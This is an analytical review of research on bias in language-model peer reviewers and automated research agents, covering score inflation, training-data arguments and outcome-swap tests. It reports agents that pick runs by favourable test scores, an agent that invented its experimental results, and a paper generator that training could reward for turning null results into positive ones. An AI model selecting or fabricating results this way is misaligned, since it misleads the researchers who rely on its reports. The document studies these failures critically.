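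The gap between the scores for good and bad papers is more informative. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, human referees scored accepted papers 1.53 points above rejected ones, while GPT-5's gap was 0.87 points. Llama's scores for the two groups were 8.00 and 8.03. GPT-5 was lenient but had some ability to rank papers, whereas Llama had almost none.

### Acceptance rates

In *All Accept, No Reject*, Verma and Landrum (2026) compared six OpenAI models with human reviewers on 137 manuscripts from a public dataset. The human reviewers accepted about 67% of the manuscripts. The models o3 and GPT-5 came close to that rate, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini accepted more than 98%.

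Even the models that accepted papers at a human-like rate did very poorly at accepting the same papers as the humans. A similar acceptance rate is weak evidence of agreement on individual papers. A reviewer that matched the humans' 67% rate by accepting papers at random would agree with their decisions 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56), and one that accepted every paper would agree 67% of the time.

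The choice of threshold affects these figures too. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini gave 1,441 papers an average score of 6.86, while human reviewers gave them 5.70. The model also scored 479 of 500 papers rejected by ICLR 2023 high enough for acceptance as posters. But Zhu and colleagues set that threshold at 5.0 so that at least 95% of the papers actually accepted as posters would clear it. Some of the rejected papers presumably had human averages above 5.0 as well, so the model's higher scoring would not explain all 479 cases.

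Huang and Zhou tested whether a better threshold solves the problem. With a threshold of 6, GPT-4o-mini identified only 4.3% of the papers in their sample that humans had rated below 6. They also had the model compare papers in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. This method identified 66.4% of those papers, although the two methods ranked papers about equally well.

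They then scored all 11,513 rated submissions to the conference and moved each method's threshold until it rejected 59.5%, the actual share of papers with human scores below 6. Agreement with the human classification, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for the direct ratings and reached 0.079 for the Elo ratings. The benefit of comparing papers in pairs had therefore come mainly from where the scores fell relative to the original threshold.

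A kappa of 0.112 is still poor. A single human referee, compared with the average of the others, reaches 0.341. The new threshold removed the effect of the shift, but it couldn't make the ratings better at distinguishing between papers. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and saw only titles and abstracts, so more capable models with full papers may do better.

### Referees who choose to use a model

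Some referees at real conferences use language models on their own initiative. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate the share of each review that a model had written, and classed reviews with a share above 15% as model-aided.

At ICLR 2024 and 2025, 10,945 papers had both a model-aided review and an unaided one. For papers that people wrote with little help from a model, the aided reviews scored 0.24 points higher. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of ICLR reviews, which found a gap of 0.14 points between reviews of the same paper and estimated that an aided review raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

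Aided reviews were more lenient mostly towards weak papers. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper, grouped the papers by its rating, and compared the remaining reviews. This avoids much of the problem of grouping papers by the same human scores that the model is compared with. Aided reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher for papers that the set-aside review had rated 3 or lower, and the gap disappeared for better papers. Papers written with a model's help were more common in the weakest group, which explains much of the apparent favouritism towards them.

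Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers, but not between referees. Referees who use a model may be busier, less expert or kinder than those who don't, and might have given higher scores anyway. A referee's opinion of the paper could also affect whether they use a model. Someone who has found a fatal flaw can explain it without help, while someone with no strong view may ask a model to fill in the form. Aided reviews would then look lenient on weak papers even if the model never influenced a score.

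Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers by itself. Nearly all its ratings were 6 or 7, whatever the paper's quality. For human-written papers from ICLR 2025, its ratings averaged 1.62 points above the human ratings, more than six times the gap in the field data. If about 15% of the referees who wrote aided reviews had copied a score like GPT-4o's and the rest had kept their own, the field gap would be about as large as the one observed. The data are also consistent with a small influence on all of these referees, or with no influence at all.

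GPT-4o's leniency also depended on the task. When it acted as an area chair and decided on 230 papers after reading their human reviews, it accepted 44, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted. A model that reviews papers leniently may therefore become strict when it reads other people's criticisms of them.

### Why inflation is not a positive-result preference

None of these gaps shows that a model prefers positive results, since it can be equally lenient towards all papers. The gaps would suggest such a preference only if they were larger for papers with positive results than for those with null results.

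Even that comparison would measure the model's preference only relative to the human one. Let A₊ and A₀ be the model's average scores for positive and null papers, and H₊ and H₀ the human averages. The difference between the two gaps is

(A₊ − H₊) − (A₀ − H₀) = (A₊ − A₀) − (H₊ − H₀).

If human reviewers take a point off papers for null results and a model does the same, comparing their scores shows no difference. A model that had fully inherited the human preference would therefore look unbiased. Only an outcome-swap test can reveal a preference that humans and models share.

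The comparison is distorted further when a model's scores span a narrower range than human scores. Suppose humans give positive papers an average of 5.5 and null papers 4.5, and the model's score is 7 + 0.5(h − 5), where h is the human score. The model then gives positive papers an average of 7.25 and null papers 6.75. These averages exceed the human ones by 1.75 points for positive papers and 2.25 for null papers, so the model seems to favour null results, even though the rule doesn't include outcomes. Researchers would need to compare positive and null papers with the same human scores, and even that would be an imperfect adjustment because human scores are partly due to chance.

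None of the datasets in these comparisons labels papers by outcome. Qin and colleagues came closest to the necessary analysis by testing whether the gap between model and human ratings varied with 16 characteristics of papers and their authors, adjusting for other differences. Title length had the largest effect. For all four models, the gap was 0.74 to 0.91 points larger for papers with long titles than for papers with short ones. It is unclear why title length matters so much, and a difference between positive and null papers could have an equally obscure cause.

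After Qin and colleagues adjusted the models' scores to match the overall average and spread of the human ratings, the models still scored papers on the societal and ethical aspects of AI higher than humans did, and papers on learning theory lower. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for models to score papers about risk and bias lower, although a paper's subject is only a rough guide to what it found.

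Researchers could add outcome labels with fairly little work. Bao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise explicit claims of no effect, no relationship or no difference, with a cross-validated accuracy of 99.5%. They applied it to the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, and found no such claim in 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science.

People would have to check at least a sample of the classifier's labels before using it on machine-learning papers. An abstract can mention a null finding in passing while its main result is positive, and it may describe a failed method as one that "performs comparably to existing approaches".

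The existing scores would then be enough for a useful first test. If one in 20 of Qin and colleagues' papers reported a null result, there would be about 354 null papers. With their standard prompt, the gaps between model and human ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.13 points, so researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.17 points in the average gap between null papers and the rest. They would still need an experiment to explain such a difference, because null papers may also be more cautiously worded.

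### Score anchors

A common remedy for inflated scores is to show the model what particular scores mean. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a reference paper for each point on the scale, choosing papers on which all the human referees had agreed. The model gave 50% of papers a score of 8 with these references, compared with 66% without them. Telling it to be a tough evaluator reduced the share of 8s to 7%, but 73% of papers then received a 6.

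Reference papers don't always reduce score inflation. When Huang and Zhou showed GPT-4o-mini the three most similar papers from an earlier year and their human scores, its inflation rose from 2.13 to 2.51 points. They suspect that the references' scores covered too little of the scale.

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, used a much stronger hint, the human score for the paper under review. The 98 research outputs came from the allied health professions, and specialists had scored each one from 1 to 4 for a university's internal assessment. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model, reviewed every output under three settings, with and without the hint.

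Without the hint, 68 of the 294 scores were too low and 82 were too high. The hint corrected 31 of the low scores and 38 of the high ones, while 35 stayed too low and 37 stayed too high. The share of correct scores rose only from 49% to 55%. These figures imply that about 51 of the 144 initially correct scores became wrong, even though the model had been given the right answer, so some of the corrections were probably due to chance. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, improved more, from 64% to 84%.

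Preiss and Yang also gave the model every possible score for each output in turn as a hint, and the final score matched the hint 32% of the time. The match rate would have been 25% if the hints had no effect, so their effect was weak on average.

The model's written reviews covered more than three-quarters of the strengths that the specialists had noted in outputs it had scored too low. But they covered less than a quarter of the weaknesses in outputs it had scored too high, even when the hint had corrected the score.

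## Arguments from the training data

Some researchers argue from the training data, without measuring any reviews, that language-model reviewers prefer positive results. Their reasoning is that models learn from published science, which mostly reports successes, so a model reviewer should favour successes too. This argument can take three forms.

A language model could learn to prefer positive or belief-confirming results from three sources in its training. The first is the scientific literature. Developers begin by training a model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text that includes many papers, and if most of those papers report positive results, the model may come to expect them. The second is human reviews, which appear in the same collection and which some developers also use for further training. A model could learn from them which results referees reward. The third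 is people's ratings of answers, since developers later train the model to give answers that people rate highly. If people prefer agreeable answers, the model may become an agreeable reviewer.

Each route would affect a reviewer differently. Training on the literature creates an expectation about results, while training on reviews can link results to scores. Training to be agreeable would probably raise the scores of both versions of the reading trial, since researchers want a kind review whichever version they submit.

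### A literature of successes

The premise of the first route is well supported. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a study of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. It also cites a comparison of 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the results. Positive results appeared in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, so selective publication may not explain the whole difference.

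Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, turns this imbalance into a number called the null result gap. For the hypotheses in a field's literature, it is

Δ = (share presented as successful) − (share that hold up).

A large replication project in psychology repeated 100 studies and confirmed about 36% of them. If 92% of hypotheses in the literature are reported as successful, the gap between reported and replicated success is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 92% is an assumption, but it is close to the figure for standard papers above. Chauhan also estimates gaps of about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates.

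The gap equals the share of hypotheses that the literature wrongly presents as successful, minus the share it wrongly presents as failures. Despite its name, it does not measure how many null results are missing. If every paper in a field reported a positive result and every result were correct, the gap would be zero, but a model trained on those papers would get no examples of null results. The 92% is therefore a better guide than the 0.56 to what a model would learn to predict.

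### The amplification index

Chauhan argues that AI systems that do research enlarge the gap in three stages. When a system searches for papers about a hypothesis, abstracts that support it tend to match the query better than records of failure do. When the system writes up what it found, it may turn mixed evidence into a tidy story. An automated reviewer may then reward the story for being fluent, confident and novel. Each stage has a multiplier, and their product is the amplification index:

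1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18.

Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily exhausts it. A system asked for ways to improve self-control could retrieve the many early studies that supported the theory and miss the large replication that found little sign of the effect. It could then write a well-referenced proposal that an automated reviewer scores highly, with nothing fabricated at any stage.

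The example is plausible, but nobody measured the multipliers. Chauhan chose them as cautious roundings of effects from related research.

| Stage | Multiplier | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1.4 | Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results |
| Generation | 1.3 | Model-written summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of cases |
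| Evaluation | 1.2 | Model judges favoured answers for their position and length |

Chauhan acknowledges that a difference of 40 percentage points is not the same as a multiplier of 1.4. The 40-point difference also concerns what people publish, which helped create the gap, so using it again for retrieval risks counting the same bias twice. The evidence for the evaluation stage does not concern results. A judge that prefers longer texts gives version A no advantage if both versions are the same length.

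Chauhan also defines every multiplier as at least 1, so the index can't represent a reviewer that corrects the bias. Lower settings still produce amplification (1.2 × 1.15 × 1.1 = 1.52, and 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33) because any product of numbers above 1 is above 1. If the reviewer were neutral, the original index would still be 1.4 × 1.3 = 1.82. Chauhan assumes the reviewer's preference in the calculation, so the result isn't evidence that the preference exists.

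It is also unclear what the index multiplies. Chauhan applies it to the psychology gap and gets about 1.22, noting that this is not a probability. But if 36% of hypotheses hold up, the gap can't exceed 0.64, even if the literature presents every one as successful. The index makes more sense if it multiplies the odds of encountering a positive result. Odds of 92 to 8 would then become about 25 to 1, raising the share of positive results from 92% to 96%. From an even split, the share would rise to 69%.

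Chauhan says the multipliers are not measurements of a deployed system and suggests testing how model judges score positive and null accounts with equal factual support. Such a test would be close to an outcome-swap test and could replace the assumed 1.2 with a measured value.

### Do models expect success?

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes a test of this expectation. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, show models only what was known at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design, and ask them to estimate each trial's chance of success. The preprint predicts that the models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

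The forecasts for failed trials are a poor measure of optimism, however. Suppose half the trials succeed, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart gives each a 50% chance. The forecasts for the failed trials look much too high, even though the forecaster isn't biased. The preprint's other main measure, the area under the ROC curve, depends only on how well a model ranks the trials, so it wouldn't change if every forecast were 20 points higher. A better measure is the average forecast minus the share of trials that succeeded. The trials should also have reported their results after the model's training data ended, since otherwise the model may have been trained on those results.

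A limited search found no study that ran this test. Before the proposal appeared, *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) predicted trial outcomes from registry descriptions, but it used a model trained on labelled outcomes, so its accuracy can't show what a general language model expects.

Forecasting studies in other fields give mixed evidence. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve performance and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the effect of each change. A line fitted to the predicted and actual effects had an intercept close to zero for every model, so on average the models predicted an effect of about zero for changes that made no difference.

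That is weaker evidence that models can anticipate null results than it looks. A model that assumed every change would do what its proposer intended would overestimate the effects of half the changes and underestimate the other half, and these errors could cancel out. Separate intercepts for the two halves would reveal the bias.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimated the size of the effects, because even for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predictions rose by only 0.61 units per unit of actual effect. This comparison has the clinical-trial problem again, since it groups forecasts by outcomes the forecaster could not know. Opus 5.5 explained 49% of the variance, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster with that accuracy would have a slope of only 0.49. Regressing actual effects on predicted ones instead gives a slope of 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. A predicted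 effect of one unit therefore corresponded to an average actual effect of about 0.8 units, so the predictions were, if anything, too large.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of studies whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021 (in squared standard deviations), compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero. The forecasts were clearly informative, but Vivalt doesn't score null results separately, and a squared error doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. The sample also contains only studies that reported results, so it leaves out the failures that researchers never write up.

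The models that Igoe and colleagues tested were too pessimistic about biological hypotheses, which seems to contradict the first route. But the researchers had selected the hypotheses so that exactly half were supported. If hypotheses of this kind usually fail in the laboratory, the low forecasts may reflect accurate knowledge of how often they fail. Telling the models to start from a probability of 50% made them somewhat better calibrated.

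The best evidence that models expect too much comes from social science. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* in which models overestimated the size of effects in social-science experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which models played the participants. These often produced larger effects than the original human studies, and significant results where those studies had found none. But playing a participant is different from forecasting a result, and simulated experiments may produce significant results more easily simply because models' answers vary less than people's.

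### Expecting a result and valuing it

A model that always predicted success would not necessarily give successful results better reviews. Suppose that, before reading the results, a model assigns a 92% probability to tutoring having a significant effect. The surprise of a result can be measured in bits as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to it. The significant result in version A then has 0.12 bits of surprise, and the nonsignificant result in version B has 3.6.

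That surprise could raise B's score for contribution or cast doubt on its method, as it could for a reviewer who already believes that tutoring works. The same expectation could therefore lead to a positive, negative or zero D. To predict which, we would need to know what the model has learned about how people judge unexpected results, and we can't learn that by counting positive papers.

Training on the published literature could even lead a model to rate the methods of null papers higher. If journals hold null results to a higher standard, the published ones will tend to come from larger and more careful studies, and a model could learn this pattern.

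A model also has little basis for treating a result as wrong because it didn't predict it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models and human experts could predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones may be better at judging which outcomes they can predict.

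### Learning from reviews

The second route, training on reviews, is more direct because reviews contain judgements. A model trained on referees' scores can copy their biases and also develop biases that the referees never had.

Suppose 20% of positive papers and 40% of null papers have a serious flaw, perhaps because small samples are more common among the null papers. Referees find every flaw, deduct two points for it and ignore the outcome. Positive papers then lose 0.4 points on average and null papers lose 0.8. A model that can't find the flaws will predict these scores more accurately if it learns to treat a null result as a sign of poor work and scores null papers 0.4 points lower than positive ones. In an outcome-swap test, the referees would have a D of zero and the model a D of 0.4.

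Referees may also reward qualities that they don't mention. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such qualities in 5,000 pairs of conference submissions where human reviewers had scored one paper clearly higher than the other. They showed a model 50 pairs and asked for five hypotheses about why the higher-scoring papers seemed stronger. They then had a model check each hypothesis against all the pairs, and repeated the process on pairs that remained unexplained. After four rounds, 20 hypotheses covered 97% of the pairs.

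Before seeing any papers, the model mostly named conventional virtues such as theoretical rigour. The hypotheses that explained the most pairs were about storytelling and connections to other research. The five hypotheses that gained the most importance accounted for 15% of the model's initial emphasis and 61% of its later emphasis, but only 21% of what human referees mentioned in their comments. Across all the hypotheses, the model's initial emphasis had a correlation of 0.49 with how often referees mentioned each quality, and its later emphasis had a correlation of −0.14. Models from three other companies gave similar results.

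The qualities that referees explicitly praised or criticised explained only 6% of the variation in their scores. Bao and colleagues suggest that unspoken criteria explain much of the rest, but disagreement between referees or crude coding of their comments would also leave variation unexplained. Twenty independent hypotheses that each fitted a pair 16% of the time by chance would also cover 97% of pairs, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. Storytelling may also fit many pairs because it is vague enough for a model to find in almost any successful paper.

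The study gives some reason to think that referees' scores reflect more than their written comments do, so a model trained on the scores could learn preferences that never appear in the comments. Its main findings don't concern whether a paper's results were positive. A successful experiment may make a better story than a failed one, but testing that would require pairs of papers that differ only in the result.

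### Learning to agree

The third route has some evidence from outside science. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that an undertaking would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The 60 scenarios concerned matters such as business, health and exams. For each one, they calculated

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

with both probabilities in per cent. The average was positive for 14 models, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism.

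The formula doesn't support that label. It equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which is symmetric in the two outcomes. A model gets +10 whether it puts success at 40% and failure at 70% or the reverse. A positive skew means a model tends to overrate whichever outcome the question asks about.

This still matters for reviewing, because a model that tends to accept whatever a question proposes could be too ready to accept a paper's claims. Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after the later stages of training. Skew fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family. Where later training makes a model more accepting, it probably inflates the scores the model gives.

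### Adding failures to the training data

If the problem comes from a lack of failures in the training data, giving models examples of failures might fix it. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes repeating the clinical-trial test under five conditions: no added context, related successes, related failures, both, and both with the causes of failure labelled. It predicts that successes alone will make the forecasts worse and that labelled failures will help most. Chauhan proposes databases of null results that systems could search. Each record would give the hypothesis, protocol, effect size and confidence interval.

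The labels would matter even more for a reviewer than for a forecaster. The preprint distinguishes studies that failed because of a flawed method, sound studies that found no effect, and studies where it is unclear which happened. A reviewer might learn to find errors from the flawed studies and learn from the sound ones that a null result doesn't imply an error. If the studies were mixed without labels, it could learn instead that null results do imply errors.

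Training on failures has improved predictions in some fields. The preprint cites a study in which training on failed chemical reactions made a language model better at predicting reaction outcomes. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model on equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses. Their most accurate version had an average squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than always answering 50%.

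Some of that improvement may have come from learning that half the hypotheses in the dataset were supported. When Igoe and colleagues trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities remained well calibrated, but it largely lost the ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. They note that calibration may have carried over because every area had equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses. Training of this kind could remove a model's tendency to predict success without making it better at judging a particular study.

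Neither experiment involved reviewing, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* calls the benefit for reviewers untested. The limited search found no later study that tested it.

Researchers could test the remedy and the three routes together on an openly available model. They could run the same outcome-swap test after its initial training, after fine-tuning on human reviews, and after training on people's ratings of its answers. If D were 0.1 at first, rose to 0.5 after the reviews and then stayed there, the reviews would be the likely source. Fine-tuning another copy on reviews together with labelled, sound null results would show whether adding the null results reduces D.

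## Studies of research agents scored by language models

Research agents plan, run and write up studies with little human help. They can produce far more ideas, experiments and drafts than anyone has time to review, so developers usually have a language model choose among them. The model's preferences can then affect which studies get finished, as well as how they score.

### Where a model's judgement enters

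The AI Scientist, developed by the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities, uses a language model to judge ideas, experiments and finished papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The older version starts from code that people supply, proposes ideas for machine-learning studies, and rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. No results exist at this stage, so a preference for positive results could affect the ratings only through the model's predictions about which ideas will work.

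The newer version, The AI Scientist-v2, writes its own code and searches through a tree of experiments. Each node is one experiment, with its code, figures and results. The system repeatedly picks nodes and modifies them to make new ones. GPT-4o chooses among the nodes that ran without errors, considering their performance metrics, how training progressed and the quality of their plots. The search has four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove or change one component at a time. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising node as the starting point for the next, and the system abandons the other branches.

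Statistical checks come late in this process. When the system asks a model to find flaws in an experiment, it instructs the model never to criticise a lack of statistical rigour, because a later step will deal with that. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system replicates the best experiments at the end of each stage, after selecting them. The system can therefore select a run that did well by chance before any replication reveals this.

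An Automated Reviewer scores the finished paper. It writes five reviews using NeurIPS guidelines, and a model acting as area chair combines them into a decision. On ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 69%. Human reviewers reached 66% in an experiment where two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions.

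The Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted papers more often than human reviewers did, and wrongly rejected them less often. It accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for humans, and rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for humans. At these rates, if an agent wrote 100 papers and 10 deserved acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would accept about eight of those 10 and about 40 of the other 90.

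Yamada and colleagues also use its scores to argue that newer models produce better papers. Newer models may well do better research, but they may also write in a way model reviewers prefer, and the scores alone can't separate the two.

*The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced the first version, overstated how well its reviewer agrees with humans. On 500 ICLR papers, the model's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while the scores of two individual human reviewers correlated at 0.14. The paper concludes that the model agrees with the average reviewer better than human reviewers agree with each other. But an average is less noisy than a single score, which favors the model in this comparison. If any two humans correlate at 0.14, one more human would correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, so the model did slightly worse than an extra human reviewer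 would have.

### Reward for training

A reviewer's scores can also change the model that writes the papers. Wu and colleagues describe an early example, in which CycleReviewer, a model trained to imitate human review scores, supplies the reward for CycleResearcher, a model that generates manuscripts. According to Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, the scores serve to build preference pairs, which tell the model which of two papers to prefer. The training method, SimPO, then minimises

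loss = −log S(c(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) − m)

for each pair, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the average log-probabilities per token that the model gives the preferred paper and the other one, S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and c and m are constants.

The scores are used in this formula only to determine which paper in a pair is preferred. Being equally lenient toward every paper therefore has no effect, but even a small preference for positive results changes the training whenever it reverses which paper scores higher.

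Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026), in *MLReplicate*, note that CycleResearcher doesn't run experiments. It generates its results as it does the rest of the text, so it can turn a null result into a positive one without any extra work. If CycleReviewer has learned a preference for positive results from human scores, training would reward CycleResearcher for doing this. An outcome-swap test of CycleReviewer would show whether it has that preference.

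### How systems from 2026 use model reviews

Several recent systems rely on a reviewer's comments more than its scores. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a reviewer criticises the novelty, rigour and direction of the work so far, and the criticism shapes the agent's next query. The system uses the reviewer when testing specific hypotheses but not in exploratory rounds. Another model writes the reviewer's instructions for each task, with criteria such as causal rigour in epidemiology or novelty in a search for biological mechanisms. A preference for certain results could therefore vary from task to task, so testing one set of instructions wouldn't rule it out in the others. The system saves the instructions, so people can check them afterwards.

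Vats and colleagues built an agent that revises papers by changing the code, running new experiments and rewriting the text. They gave it 25 rejected and five borderline ICLR papers. In the first condition, the original human reviews guided the first revision and a model reviewer guided the next four. In the second, the model reviewer guided all five. In the third, the agent received the same general instruction to review its own work for each revision.

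Scores rose more with the reviewer's guidance than without it. But the same reviewer gave both the guidance and the scores, so some of the gain may come from satisfying that reviewer. Vats and colleagues checked this with Stanford Reviewer, a separate system that the agent never saw, and its scores rose too. But they applied it only to the condition that began with human reviews, so this check can't confirm that guided revision beats unguided revision. Stanford Reviewer may also share the first reviewer's preferences.

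The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only two of 18 in the underlying idea, which it had to leave unchanged. This pattern is encouraging because an agent can actually run missing experiments. It also goes further than the simulated revisions in *LLM-REVal*, where the agent invented its results. But rising scores alone can't show whether the agent found better evidence or tried more variants and kept the most favourable.

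Other systems restrict the reviewer's role. *WARA* (2026), on wireless communications research, uses a model to grade finished manuscripts, with a prompt to act as a strict reviewer and justify each score with evidence visible in the manuscript. *Paper Pilot* (2026) uses model reviewers to find gaps and recommend changes, but only people can approve a paper as valid or release it. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), warns that the reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the system it judges, so the two may share blind spots.

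### The inversion test

The most direct evidence on how results affect selection inside an agent comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another openly available research agent. They invented a task to make sure the models hadn't seen it in training. A program must label sequences of coloured shapes "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule, for example that a sequence has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red.

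Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three sets. A program learns from the training set, and researchers compare versions of the program on the validation set. They should use the test set only once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version works on new data. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, they partly select for luck, and the score they report will tend to be too high.

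Luo and colleagues had each agent carry out research projects on the task and log every attempt. From each project they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They showed these to the agent's selection mechanism and recorded which one it chose. They then inverted only the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation had the worst test score and the worst had the best. They repeated this ten times for each of 20 projects, giving 200 choices per agent in each condition.

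A selector that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both conditions. The table shows that neither agent did.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
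| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the lowest-ranked candidate with the original scores, but did so about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still chose the top-ranked candidate most often, possibly because it scores each candidate separately. The AI Scientist-v2 compares all five at once, which may make the highest test score stand out.

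The 200 choices are not independent, because each of the 20 projects supplied ten of them, but the reported p-values (below 10⁻³⁰ for The AI Scientist-v2) treat them as if they were. Even so, the effect is not limited to a few unusual projects. The lowest-ranked candidate won 98 times, and each project can account for at most ten of those wins, so it won in at least ten projects.

Not every such choice was clearly a mistake. A test score estimates performance on new data, so a selector looking for the best program has some reason to use it. With 10,000 test examples, picking the best of five equally good programs would inflate a reported accuracy of 80% by only about half a percentage point. But the inverted candidates, which did worst on training and validation data and best on similar test data, should have looked suspicious. Such a program probably has a bug or a fault in its evaluation,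 and a careful researcher would check for both before choosing it.

The inversion test resembles an outcome-swap test, since the plan and code stay the same while a result changes. It shows that these agents select attempts with favourable outcomes, but not that a model reviewer would mark down a null result. All five candidates try to solve the same task, so a low test score means that an attempt worked badly, whereas a null result can answer a question well. The designers of The AI Scientist-v2 also told its selector to consider performance, so the preference needn't have come from human reviewing.

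In a closer test, the selector would choose which of two studies is more worth writing up. Both would compare a new method with an old one, using the same plan and code. In one study, the new method would improve accuracy by three points. In the other, the results would rule out any improvement above half a point.

Even without such a test, the finding matters because it affects which results reviewers see. If an agent drops the attempts in which its method failed, its papers will mostly report successes, and even a neutral reviewer can't restore the missing failures. Luo and colleagues measured this selection directly, whereas Chauhan assumed the multipliers in the amplification index.

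### Benchmarks and metrics

An agent could also favour good results before running anything, by choosing easy datasets. Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and asked each agent to choose four. In one condition, they also listed a reference score for each dataset, representing the best earlier result, and these scores were lower for harder datasets.

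The next table shows the choices of The AI Scientist-v2.

| Difficulty | Without reference scores | Change in percentage points | With reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.0% | +29.1 | 47.1% |
| Moderate | 17.9% | −1.5 | 16.4% |
| Standard | 22.6% | −11.1 | 11.5% |
| Hard | 18.2% | −9.2 | 9.0% |
| Extreme | 23.3% | −7.4 | 15.9% |

Showing the system reference scores clearly made it choose easy datasets more often. It may have been looking for an easy success, but a high reference score is also harder to beat, so it may instead have favoured high numbers or treated them as a sign of a reliable dataset. The percentages cover only the research plans that named their datasets, which were 308 of 1,000 without the reference scores and 350 of 1,000 with them.

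Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. Of the runs that made a choice, 82.4% with reference scores and 79.6% without them took the first four datasets on the list. Luo and colleagues had shuffled the list each time, so choosing by position was arbitrary and didn't favour any result.

They found little sign of selective reporting either. They defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They then added errors to selected test labels so that one measure or the other came out lower. An agent reporting selectively would include only the higher score.

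When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was less favourable. Its logs show that it chose the measure while planning, before it had any results. When the colour measure came first, it reported both measures in all but three of the 20 runs. In those three it reported only the shape measure, and all three were among the ten runs in which that measure was more favourable. With so few runs, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

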